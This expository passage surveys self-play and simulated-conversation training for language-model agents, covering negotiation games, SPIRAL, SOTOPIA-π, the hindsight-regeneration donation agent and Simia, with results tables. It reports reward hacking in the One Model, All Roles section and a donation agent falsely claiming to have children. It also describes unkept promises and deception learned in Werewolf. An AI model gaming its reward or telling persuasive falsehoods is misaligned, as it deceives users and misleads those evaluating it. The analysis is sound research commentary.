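A fixed set of transcripts shows how the generator played against the opponents it faced. In self-play, the newly trained model replaces the old one as every player after each round of training, so the next transcripts contain both better moves by the agent and better replies from its opponents. Because the opponents are copies of the agent, they are always as strong as it is, whereas an agent that always beats a fixed opponent has little left to learn from it.

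AlphaGo and similar programs used self-play to improve far beyond human level, which makes self-play the most promising way for an agent to exceed the limits of the model that wrote its training transcripts. Whether it works as well for language is less clear. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still lists the question of where self-play works beyond two-player board games as open.

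### Why the guarantee needs a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average payoff of policy $\pi$ against policy $\sigma$ when they take turns to move first. Then $u(\pi,\sigma)=-u(\sigma,\pi)$, so a policy averages zero against its own copy. Suppose self-play arrives at a policy $\pi^*$ that no other policy can beat on average. For every opponent $\sigma$,

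$$u(\pi^*,\sigma)=-u(\sigma,\pi^*)\ge 0.$$

This policy does not lose on average to anyone, including opponents it has never met.

In a fully cooperative game, both players get the same payoff. Self-play may find a policy $\pi^*$ such that an agent's copy could not do better by switching to another policy, so that $u(\sigma,\pi^*)\le u(\pi^*,\pi^*)$ for every $\sigma$. The agent's score with a stranger then can't exceed its score with its copy, but this condition doesn't limit how much lower it can be. If two drivers each score a point for keeping to the same side of the road, an agent that has learned to keep left scores one with its copy and zero with anyone who keeps right.

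Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) note in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that even the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games covers only certain types of game and assumes enough model capacity and computing power. An agent that learns only to beat its latest copy can also cycle between strategies, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The guarantee does not apply to Werewolf, in which hidden werewolves try to outlast a group of villagers, because the game has many players and requires cooperation within each team.

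### Deal or No Deal

Liao and colleagues tested self-play in Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game that they could make cooperative or competitive. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the three kinds of item and can score at most 10. The players discuss the split in ordinary language until one submits a private proposal listing the items that player wants. The other must then submit a proposal without further discussion. If the two proposals add up to exactly the available items, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both score zero.

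If a player's own items are worth $X$ and the partner's are worth $Y$, the player's reward is $X+\lambda Y$. The original game has $\lambda=0$ and is semi-competitive, since the players want different things but both lose if they fail to agree. With $\lambda=1$ the game is fully cooperative, and with $\lambda=-1$ it is strictly competitive.

Liao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the rules but no example dialogues. In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, which gave 1,000 transcripts, one from each player's side of each game. They then fine-tuned the model on the transcripts that scored above the round's average. This method is filtered cloning with a threshold that rises as the model improves.

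| Average score | Semi-competitive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with its copy, before training | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 with its copy, after training | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 with its copy, untrained | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Highest possible average with a copy | 7.5 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 with people, before training | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-3.5 with people, after training | 4.9 | 11.6 |

The trained model reached about 80% of the highest possible average when playing with its copy, and GPT-4 reached a little under 60%. This shows that a weaker model can overtake a stronger one with practice, but GPT-4 had no practice and did not play against people in this study.

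The human players were crowd workers who earned most of their pay from the points they scored, and they played 1,175 games across all versions of the model. The gains from self-play largely carried over to games with people, which is the best evidence in the study that the model had learned more than a way of communicating that works only with itself. In the cooperative game, the untrained model scored 4.6 with people because they helped it work around its mistakes, which they had less reason to do in the semi-competitive game.

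### More deals, but hardly better ones

Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement with a copy of itself in 6.8% of games. It invented items, misstated its own item values and made proposals that contradicted what it had just agreed to. A bad prompt does not explain these failures, because even the best of ten alternative prompts had an average score of only 0.52 in the semi-competitive game and 1.17 in the cooperative one.

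In semi-competitive games between copies of the model, the average score per agreement (the average score divided by the agreement rate) was about 5.9 before training and 6.0 after, though the first figure is rough because it relies on a rounded score of 0.4. After training, the model scored about as much in a typical game as it had before training in a typical game that ended in agreement. In the cooperative game, the average per agreement rose from about 10 to 13, so the deals themselves also improved.

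An agreement is Pareto-optimal if no other split would give one player more without giving the other less. The published rates show how many of the agreements met this standard:

| Game and partner | Games with an agreement, before and after | Share of agreements that were Pareto-optimal, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, own copy | 6.8% → 96.4% | 32% → 48% |
| Semi-competitive, people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 67% → 64% |
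| Cooperative, own copy | 6.8% → 91.0% | 85% → 98% |
| Cooperative, people | 32.7% → 64.0% | 50% → 59% |

The model reached far more agreements with both people and its copy, but the quality of its deals improved more clearly with the copy. The early shares with people are based on few agreements, so small changes in them mean little. Liao and colleagues found the same pattern in the semi-competitive scores. With people, scores were higher in later rounds (a correlation of 0.29), but the correlation vanished (−0.04) when they excluded games without an agreement. Between copies, excluding these games lowered the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.34.

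Liao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned to follow the rules, keep track of the items and close a deal. They saw no sign that it had acquired new negotiating tactics. Formatting and rule errors fell from 14% of semi-competitive games and 56% of cooperative games to below 1%. Inconsistent messages, as labelled by GPT-4, fell from about a quarter of all messages to about a twentieth.

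### Where the improvement stopped

The average score in the first round was so low that the filter kept every transcript that scored more than a few tenths of a point. In practice, these were the transcripts from the roughly 34 games that ended in an agreement, and these few successes were enough to start the improvement. Self-play did not improve two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-2-70B, even in the first round, because they scored above zero too rarely.

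Liao and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on GPT-4's successful games before self-play. This alone raised its average score with a copy of itself to 5.5 in the semi-competitive game and 11.3 in the cooperative one. Both scores exceed GPT-4's averages of 4.3 and 8.8, probably because the training set left out GPT-4's failures. Self-play then raised GPT-3.5's averages only to 5.8 and 11.4. A model that started from 300 human games reached 6.2 in the semi-competitive game.

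Very different starting points thus led to similar final scores when copies of the model played each other, and better starting data mainly reduced the number of rounds needed. This suggests that the final level depended less on the starting data than on the model or the training method, provided there were enough successes to begin with.

Longer self-play training eventually lowered the models' scores with people. The model that had started from GPT-4's semi-competitive games rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds of self-play, then fell to 3.6 in the third, although its score with a copy of itself barely changed. In the main cooperative experiment, the score with people peaked at 11.6 before the tenth round. After ten rounds, the model reached an agreement with people in 64% of games, which limits its average score to about 9.6 if the highest possible average is 15. Its messages had also grown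 longer, and some people did not read them to the end.

Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to adapt fully to its own copy. They also suggest that a language model trained on text by many people may behave more like a varied group of partners than a single partner. The later decline with people fits the first explanation better.

### A private convention in the competitive game

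The theoretical guarantee applies to strict competition, yet strict competition gave the worst results. Few games produced a positive score, so Liao and colleagues also trained on games that ended in an agreement with a score of zero. The model reached agreements with its copy more and more often, but it did not improve against GPT-4 in 100 games per round, and in preliminary tests it failed to reach an agreement with people about 95% of the time.

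The model had learned to list the items its opponent should receive instead of the items it wanted. Suppose Ann and Ben are splitting three books and two hats, and they agree that Ann gets one book and both hats while Ben gets two books. If each submits the other's share, the proposals still add up to three books and two hats, so the game accepts them. If only Ann does this, both players claim two books and nobody claims the hats, so the deal fails. The convention therefore works perfectly when the model plays a copy of itself, but almost never when it plays anyone else.

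Good play can produce a low agreement rate here. A player who always claims every item can never score below zero, because either the proposals clash or the opponent has asked for nothing. No player can guarantee more than zero against a competent opponent. But reversed proposals are a mistake in any version of the game. Ten rounds of filtered cloning evidently did not produce the policy that the theorem describes. The scores between copies could not reveal this, because they always average zero in a zero-sum game.

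### Playing against the current copy at every step

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced rounds of cloning with online reinforcement learning. They trained several open models on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker) and Simple Negotiation, where players trade goods they value differently and the player whose holdings gain more value wins. The current model played both sides, and they updated it after every 128 samples, for 400 steps.

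Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of the player's skill. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the results for each game $G$ and seat $p$, and reinforced the moves of a match with result $R$ according to $R-b_{G,p}$. Without this correction, the model's reasoning before its moves shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within the first 200 steps.

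The model's results against earlier versions of itself are hard to interpret. It won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against the version from 16 steps earlier, both early and late in training. If it won 51.5% each time and these advantages added up over 400 steps, the final model would beat the original about 82% of the time. But if the model was cycling through strategies that each beat the one before, it could have won just as often without becoming any stronger.

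Games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash provide an outside measure. The last column includes three further games that were not part of the training.

| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Simple Negotiation | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% | – |
| Base model | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| Base model after self-play | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% | 59.5% |
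| Instruction-tuned model | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% | 57.6% |

Self-play more than tripled the model's average win rate against an opponent it had not trained with. But the base model was very weak to start with, and random moves did better in two of the three training games. In Pig Dice, one of the additional games, the base model won 0.2% of the time, while a version trained only on tic-tac-toe won 97.6%. A model learns nothing about dice from tic-tac-toe, so the base model had probably been failing at something more basic, such as producing a valid move.

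The instruction-tuned model had no self-play training on these games but won almost as often overall as the self-play model, and it did clearly better in Simple Negotiation, the training game closest to a real conversation. Self-play improved the base model far beyond its own average, but only to roughly the level that ordinary instruction training reaches.

### What self-play adds after imitation

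*GameSmith* (2026), the successor to *SPIRAL*, separates the contribution of a stronger generator from that of self-play. Li, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games, checked them with a program, and expanded them into hundreds of variants. Small models first imitated games that the larger Qwen3-32B had played against itself, then trained through their own self-play.

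For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating the larger model's games raised the average score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play then raised it to 64.9%. Imitation thus produced about seven eighths of the total gain. For the other three models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

Liu and colleagues had found the opposite, that self-play helped more than imitation. On a different set of reasoning tests, imitating 25,000 games by Qwen3-32B raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0% to 39.7%, while self-play without imitation raised it to 44.5%. Differences in the imitation procedure probably explain much of the disagreement, because Li and colleagues got a 15-point gain from imitation even on the three *SPIRAL* games. Self-play seems to add most when the model has not already learned the basics in another way.

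Reasoning tests measure a side effect of the training. Li and colleagues also tested the models' playing strength against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using 54 game variants that the models had not trained on. The table shows the share of best-of-three series that each model won.

| Training games | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The three *SPIRAL* games | 26.7% | 33.5% |
| The larger *GameSmith* collection | 39.7% | 42.5% |

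The second gain, 2.8 points, is about the size of the sampling error with 702 series per result, so it may be due to chance. The first gain is more reliable, and most of it came from negotiation games, where the share rose from 32.7% to 51.0%. Even after self-play, both models lost more series than they won against an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. The one trained on the *SPIRAL* games still lost a quarter of its board games through illegal moves or overlong replies.

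The training logs also show one way self-play can run out of useful games. On the three *SPIRAL* games, draws rose from 7–13% of games at the start to 25–31% at the end. Two good players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and if every available move leads to a draw, the result doesn't show which move was better. Generating more games is therefore of little use if they repeat the same few games. In the larger collection, draws stayed at or below about 15%.

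A stronger generator does not always help more. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports that agents won more often after imitating stronger players, but that the benefit shrank when the skill gap became too large.

### When the model also keeps the score

In all these games, a program determines the result. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) hid the true score and had each model judge its own moves. Most of its seven games have a single player, so this is self-training rather than self-play, but the model still learns from its own transcripts. Qwen3-8B practised under lenient rules, then trained on the moves it had rated highly and on corrected versions of those it had rated poorly. The researchers tested it under stricter rules after each of 19 training rounds.

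- **Trust Evolution**, in which the player repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with or cheat an opponent, improved the most. The score rose from 0 to a peak of 30, but averaged only 8.7 over the 19 rounds.
- **Snake** reached a score of 1 in three separate rounds and fell back to 0 each time.
- **Chess**, here a puzzle about the positions of pieces on an unusual board, stayed at 0 for most of the training and ended at 0.07.
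- **Minesweeper, Tetris and the arithmetic puzzle Nullify** stayed at 0 throughout.
- **Plants-vs-Zombies** fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed at exactly 6.

The three games that stayed at zero resemble Mixtral and Llama-2 in Deal or No Deal. Shi and colleagues suspect that practice produced too few successes to learn from, although they did not check the transcripts. The unchanging score in Plants-vs-Zombies suggests that the model settled on one poor way of playing and kept to it in later rounds.

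A separate test of seven commercial models casts some doubt on the obvious explanation, wrong self-assessments. The models and the program agreed on whether a move had earned anything 88% of the time in Plants-vs-Zombies, 67% in Trust Evolution and 50% in the chess puzzle, but more accurate judgements did not predict more improvement at the next test (correlation −0.01). Those models learned by keeping notes or past games in their prompts, so the result may not apply to Qwen3-8B's training. Still, the result suggests that recognising a good move is easier than turning it into a rule for new situations.

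### Practising with copies or with outsiders

If an agent trained by self-play overfits to copies of itself, a developer could train it against a fixed outside opponent instead. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *MARSHAL*, using Qwen3-4B. They tested the agents against programs that search ahead or play an equilibrium strategy, and normalised the scores so that higher is better.

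Agents trained through self-play did better in games they had not practised than agents trained against a fixed expert. An agent that trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert scored 88.0 in that game when moving first, compared with 75.3 for a self-play agent. In Connect Four, which neither had practised, it scored 20.4, compared with 30.7 for the self-play agent. Among agents trained on Kuhn poker, the one that faced a fixed expert did nearly as well in that game as the self-play agent but scored zero in every other game.

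Yuan and colleagues also included Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. An agent trained on three games together improved by 22.9% in a harder version of Hanabi, but its only partners were copies of itself, so it is unclear whether it learned to give clearer hints or to use a private code. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which Hanabi agents trained by self-play often failed with other partners.

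Training against outside opponents can also make an agent worse against strong players. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained small neural networks, not language models, to play the two-player card game Exploding Kittens. One version of the training included more games against fixed outside opponents. The resulting agents were the hardest for a random player, a rule-based program and two language models to beat, but their average rank in a playoff among trained agents was 17.7 out of 20.

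The playoff also confirms that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are a practical problem. Among the 20 best agents, 15% of all groups of three formed such a cycle. In a larger tournament of 50 agents, the agent that won the most games ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten. An agent's single rating, or its win over a recent copy of itself, can therefore be a poor guide to its strength.

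The same experiment is the clearest case of agents trained by self-play outperforming language models. The trained agents beat Qwen3-30B-A3B by 8.5 games to 1 and Gemma-4-31B by 6.5 to 1, although both models had the same information and a list of the allowed moves. But the agents had an easy start, because they could choose only legal moves and their first opponent played at random. Even an untrained agent would win about half of its games, so the agents never had the shortage of successes that stopped Mixtral and Llama-2.

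The language models also gave the strongest move some probability. A player under attack can pass the attack on with two extra turns, and the trained agents did this in 31.9% of their attacks. Qwen3-30B did it in 0.6%, although its instructions explained the rule. Cloning the winners of Qwen's own games would make the move more common, but slowly. In self-play without draws, exactly half of the players win, so one round can at most double a move's frequency among the winners, and going from 0.6% to 31.9% would take at least six rounds. If the move raised the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, each round would multiply its frequency by at most about 1.2, and the same increase would take at least 22 rounds, more than twice as many as Liao and colleagues ran.

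## Experiments with simulated conversations

A conversation with a customer or a student, unlike a game, has no rules that determine the result or the other speaker's replies. An agent trained on simulated conversations therefore needs to be tested with people as well as with simulated partners.

### Conversations written to succeed or fail

A language model can write a convincing conversation between a customer and a travel agent without being a good travel agent itself. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) presents a training method based on this difference. Its imagination engine uses GPT-3.5 to produce scored transcripts from only a description of the task.

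GPT-3.5 first listed the kinds of people the agent might talk to. For a travel agency offering 18 activities, it named adventurers, indecisive travellers, budget-conscious travellers, luxury seekers and family planners. For lessons about reinforcement learning, the students ranged from laypeople to researchers.

The engine then picks one of these personas and an outcome, success or failure, and prompts GPT-3.5 to write a whole dialogue that fits both. One prompt described a budget-conscious customer who likes food tours and an agent who ends up suggesting something the customer does not like.

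In the last step, a critique, GPT-3.5 rewrote the dialogues so that customers revealed their preferences gradually and their mood at the end matched the outcome. In the first drafts, customers had often revealed their preferences before anyone asked, which left the agent nothing to find out. The engine produced 50,000 dialogues this way for the lessons.

The prompt fixes the reward at 1 or 0 before GPT-3.5 writes a conversation to match, so nobody judges how well the agent did. An agent trained on these conversations can learn only what pleases customers as GPT-3.5 portrays them. If GPT-3.5 wrongly associates long lists of options with happy customers, the successful dialogues will contain long lists, and reinforcement learning will favour them.

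Hong, Levine and Dragan trained a GPT-2 model on the dialogues with ILQL, the offline method that did so well in the maze. The reward arrives only at the end of a dialogue, and the learned values then adjust the probabilities of a language model $\pi_{LM}$:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{LM}(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}.$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the next token, $V(s)$ the value of the conversation at that point and $\beta$ the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta=5$, the adjustment multiplies the probability of a token whose value is 0.2 above $V(s)$ by $e^1\approx2.7$, relative to that of a token whose value equals $V(s)$.

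### The agent against the model that wrote its data

Twelve people talked to the trained agent and to GPT-3.5, three times each in both tasks, without knowing which was which. GPT-3.5 was prompted to find out about the user before answering. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Lessons: GPT-3.5 | Lessons: trained agent | Travel: GPT-3.5 | Travel: trained agent |
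|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Natural dialogue | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Useful questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The small agent outscored the much larger model on every measure, though its lead in completing the travel task is small enough to be due to chance.

In another test, GPT-3.5 played 50 customers, each of whom would enjoy one activity. The trained agent found that activity within 15 utterances for 86% of the customers and GPT-3.5 for 82%, a difference of two customers. The agent's first recommendation was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 often recommended a range of activities, which gave it more chances to name the right one. Its utterances averaged 118 tokens, compared with 43 for the agent.

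Hong, Levine and Dragan noticed that the simulated customers made the task too easy. The customers' prompts specified what they wanted, which a real traveller may not know, and they often stated their tastes plainly. The simulated test may also favour the trained agent, because the same model played the customers in the test and wrote the customers in the agent's training data.

The trained agent therefore did better than GPT-3.5's average in the same role. However, when GPT-3.5 wrote whole dialogues, it had access to the customer's persona and the outcome, and in the published examples it gave the agent short, natural lines. In live conversation it had access to neither and tended to send questionnaires. Some of the trained agent's advantage may thus come from imitating the dialogues GPT-3.5 wrote rather than from reinforcement learning. Including an ordinary clone in the live conversations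 would have tested this, but the researchers compared clones only in selected difficult situations.

For that comparison, the researchers looked for behaviour missing from the data, such as a student who overestimates their knowledge or a customer who dislikes the first suggestion. They played the human themselves and prepared three openings per task, and the twelve users rated how each agent continued.

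| Overall satisfaction | Clone | Filtered clone | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Travel | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

When a customer worried about the cost of a shopping trip, the filtered clone made a general promise to respect the budget, while the agent trained with reinforcement learning offered cheaper options. The filtered clone had learned only from dialogues that ended well, so it had seen few customers who needed to be won back. However, the six openings were chosen for their difficulty, so they provide little evidence about ordinary conversations, in which the researchers expected cloning and reinforcement learning to perform similarly.

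Gains were smaller in a broader test with single replies. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, trained small models on human dialogues, had each model generate replies, and then trained it further on those replies. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to the human's reply, as scored by an automatic measure. In retail customer service, 27.6% of the original model's replies earned the reward. Filtered cloning raised the share to 30.7%, and a method that learned from both good and bad replies, each labelled with its score, raised it to 32.1%. In film ticketing, the better method raised the share by only 1.4 percentage points.

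Sodhi and colleagues suspect that stitching is impossible in such data because differently worded replies never lead back to a shared history. Their reward covers one reply at a time, so it cannot credit a question that only helps three turns later. The gains of a few points therefore do not establish an upper limit on gains over whole conversations, but they are useful to weigh against results from a dozen users.

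### Adding the reply that nobody gave

Offline learning has little to work with if the transcripts contain hardly any good moves. This is likely in tasks that people also find hard, such as persuading a sceptic to give money to charity. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, add the missing moves afterwards. They began with 1,017 human conversations in which one person asked another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children, and 1,053 in which one person gave another emotional support. Their method has four steps:

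1. GPT-3.5 reads a finished conversation, picks three places where the agent could have said something better, and writes the better replies. The method uses one of the three at random.
2. A second model continues the conversation from the new reply to the end and writes both speakers' lines.
3. A prompted model scores the new conversation, guided by scored examples from the original data.
4. ILQL trains a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the original and regenerated conversations together, which number five times as many as the originals.

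The first step is easier than replying well in a live conversation, because GPT-3.5 is given the person's reaction. If a donor turned out to distrust charities, the better reply can address that distrust in advance. The trained agent does not have the reaction when it replies, so it has to learn from many examples which replies tend to work given only the conversation so far.

In the second step, the researchers found that language models without further training simulated people who were too agreeable and formal, which made the new replies look more effective than they were. They therefore trained the second model on the human conversations. For some continuations, they used a version trained only on the quarter of these conversations with the lowest rewards, so that the data would also include people who are hard to win over.

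Regeneration gives ILQL more actions to learn from. It adds replies that GPT-3.5 writes with knowledge of the person's reactions, so the agent can learn replies that none of the original speakers gave. The agent can do better than the best recorded conversation, but the new replies are still limited to those GPT-3.5 could generate.

Fifteen people tested the donation agents. GPT-3.5 also played donors with four personality types, in 400 conversations per agent. The table shows the average reward, which depends on the amount donated.

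| Agent | With people | With simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted to choose a strategy at each turn | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Clone of the best quarter of the human conversations | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Clone of the best quarter after regeneration | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, conversations invented by GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, regenerated conversations | 0.57 | 0.85 |

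The agent trained on regenerated conversations clearly did best with simulated donors, but with people it led GPT-3.5 by only 0.06. Donations varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.75 for the best agent) that even 45 conversations per agent would leave a standard error of about 0.11. The test with people therefore does not show that the agent is more persuasive than GPT-3.5, or that regenerated conversations are better training data than invented ones.

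The agent's lead over GPT-3.5 was 0.45 in simulation, more than seven times its lead with human volunteers. Hong, Lin and colleagues point out that half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, a larger share than among the volunteers, and that their agent is especially good with sceptics. The agent may also have learned what persuades GPT-3.5, which had suggested the better replies and then played the donors. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

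The results for emotional support are more convincing, and all of them come from human users. Fifteen users rated how bad they felt before and after talking about a problem they chose. Their negative emotion fell by an average of 1.7 points on a five-point scale with the new agent, 1.4 with a filtered clone of the regenerated conversations and 1.2 with prompted GPT-3.5. The users also found the new agent more helpful than GPT-3.5, rating it 4.2 compared with 3.4.

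A reward based on donations does not penalise false statements. In one published conversation, a potential donor said they had their own children to worry about, and the agent answered that it had children too. If such claims bring in money, training will make them more common.

### A small model trained on GPT-4's conversations

SOTOPIA is a simulated social world in which two characters meet, each with a private goal. For example, one friend may want company on a weekend trip, while the other has reasons to stay at home. A judge then rates how far each character achieved their goal on a scale from 0 to 10.

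*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used this world to train Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each round of training, GPT-4 wrote 100 new situations, and models played each one with ten pairs of characters. In the first round, GPT-4 played both characters, and Mistral-7B learned to imitate the conversations that GPT-4 rated highly. The resulting model then played both characters and learned to imitate the top fifth of its own conversations in each situation, again by GPT-4's ratings.

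The researchers tested the models in 14 hard situations with GPT-3.5 as the conversation partner. GPT-4 and human raters judged the same 28 conversations per model.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
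| Trained on GPT-4's, then its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

By GPT-4's ratings, training closed 93% of the distance between the untrained model and GPT-4. By people's ratings, it closed 59%.

The first figure is also partly due to a lucky sample. In a larger set of 140 conversations in the same hard situations, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.34 and itself 5.92, and the second stage of training added only 0.09 points. Across all 90 situations, hard and easy, GPT-4 rated both models 7.62. These larger sets had no human ratings because of the cost.

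### When the judge also chose the training data

GPT-4 wrote the first transcripts, selected which ones to imitate, and rated the result. To see why this is a problem, suppose that a judge's score has three parts:

$$s=q+b+\varepsilon.$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the conversation, $b$ is a bias towards certain features of the text, such as politeness or a familiar style, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. A filter that keeps high scores favours conversations with high values of all three. The clone can learn the features behind $q$ and $b$, but not $\varepsilon$, which does not correspond to anything in the text. If the same judge rates the clone, the measured gain is the change in $q$ plus the change in $b$.

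GPT-4's rating of Mistral-7B rose by 2.46 points, while human raters' rose by 1.40. If the human ratings represent true quality, GPT-4's bias grew by the remaining 1.06 points. Random errors in the filter would have made training less effective but would not have widened the gap between GPT-4 and the human raters.

Much of the gap opened when the model imitated GPT-4's conversations, possibly because the small model learned GPT-4's manner, which GPT-4 rates highly, more easily than GPT-4's ability to get results. This is a conjecture, since the study did not examine which features GPT-4 overrated. GPT-4's ratings of individual conversations also correlated less with human ratings for the final model (0.58) than for GPT-4's own conversations (0.86).

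With 28 conversations per model, the human ratings are uncertain too. The difference of 0.96 points between GPT-4 and the final model has a p-value of 0.21, so chance could easily have produced it. Neither the human ratings nor the ratings GPT-4 gave can establish whether the student caught up with its generator. A judge that chose the training data will tend to underestimate the remaining gap, so a test of whether an agent has reached its generator's level needs a judge that played no part in training.

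People also rated how well the agent's partner, GPT-3.5, achieved its goal. GPT-3.5 scored 3.64 out of 10 when it talked to GPT-4 and 5.55 when it talked to the final trained model, which itself scored 4.29. Wang, Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of agreements that satisfy both sides. It could equally mean that the trained model concedes too much, which would be a fault in a sales agent.

### One model in every role

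The SOTOPIA-π agent learned from two fixed sets of conversations. *One Model, All Roles* instead uses online reinforcement learning in the same simulated social world. A Qwen2.5-7B model plays both characters, and GPT-5 scores each character at the end of the conversation on seven criteria, including the goal, the relationship and whether the character kept a secret. Each character's reward is its total score.

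Each character takes up to five turns, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which turns contributed to it. The method therefore first estimates how much each turn improved the expected outcome, then uses that estimate as the turn's reward and distributes it among the turn's tokens.

Scores from conversations between copies of the model are a poor measure of progress here too, because one character's gain is often the other's loss. The researchers instead had the trained model hold 100 conversations with the original Qwen model, and GPT-5-Chat rated both sides. They then repeated the test with SOTOPIA-RL, a version of the same Qwen model trained with rewards for single utterances, as the partner. The new model scored moderately higher than both on the criteria used in its training, and its lead was larger on five additional measures, such as empathy and willingness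 to compromise.

This comparison sets the trained model against only its starting point and one rival, not a stronger model such as GPT-5. It includes no conversations with people and no human ratings. The judge used in the test is also closely related to the one used in training, so the gains may include the kind of bias that appeared in SOTOPIA-π.

In one of the printed examples, a character who wants fried chicken promises a friend who is trying to eat healthily that they will go to a salad bar tomorrow if they have chicken tonight. The researchers count such promises as a social skill. The simulation ends before tomorrow, so the character never has to keep the promise, and a judge that gives credit for promises encourages the model to make them freely.

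The models also showed cruder forms of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They repeated their instructions, mixed languages or wrote in broken formats. If such a conversation happened to end well, the reward also applied to the bad turns, and training made them more frequent.

The researchers used three countermeasures, without which training easily broke down. They began with supervised training on good conversations, had GPT-5 check every turn and removed the reward for any turn that failed, and stopped training when too many turns failed or the model's outputs became steadily more random. The turn-by-turn check makes the method depend even more heavily on GPT-5, which now determines both which outcomes count as good and which sentences are acceptable.

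The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf, where the rules determine the winner, but this objective score does not remove the problem. One team always wins, so if both talk nonsense, one still earns the full reward. With the countermeasures in place, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when they used the trained model. Werewolves who survived had hidden their identity in 59% of cases, compared with 35% for those who were eliminated. This suggests that deception helps a werewolf survive, but it does not show how much of the deception came from training.

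### Customer service with invented tools

A customer-service agent has to look up orders and change bookings as well as talk. To train one, developers usually build working copies of the databases and tools, which takes a lot of engineering. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) had language models generate the tools' responses instead.

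Simia started with about 5,000 existing transcripts from airline and retail customer service. For each new conversation, GPT-5 or o4-mini, two reasoning models from OpenAI, received one of these transcripts as an example, along with the list of tools and the company's rules. The model then wrote the whole conversation in a single pass, including the customer's requests, the agent's actions and the data that the tools would have returned. A program repaired formatting errors and rejected calls to nonexistent tools, but the returned data was not checked against a real database. Several open models were then trained to imitate the resulting 90,000 transcripts.

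The test was τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which GPT-4.1 plays the customer. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (wrote transcripts) | 58.0 | 77.2 | 67.6 |
| o4-mini (wrote transcripts) | 57.0 | 69.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after training | 56.0 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.0 | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | 25.0 | 48.7 | 36.9 |

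The student did not outperform either of the models that wrote its data, although it came close on the airline tasks. It outperformed GPT-4o, but GPT-4o wrote none of the transcripts, so that result is not evidence about the generator's limit. Theory predicts that the student would not outperform its generators, because it cloned the new transcripts without selecting the best ones by score.

The averages also depend on the simulated customer. The student and o4-mini differ by 4.3 points, less than the largest shift Seshadri and colleagues saw when another model played the user. All these agents might do worse with real customers, as agents did in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

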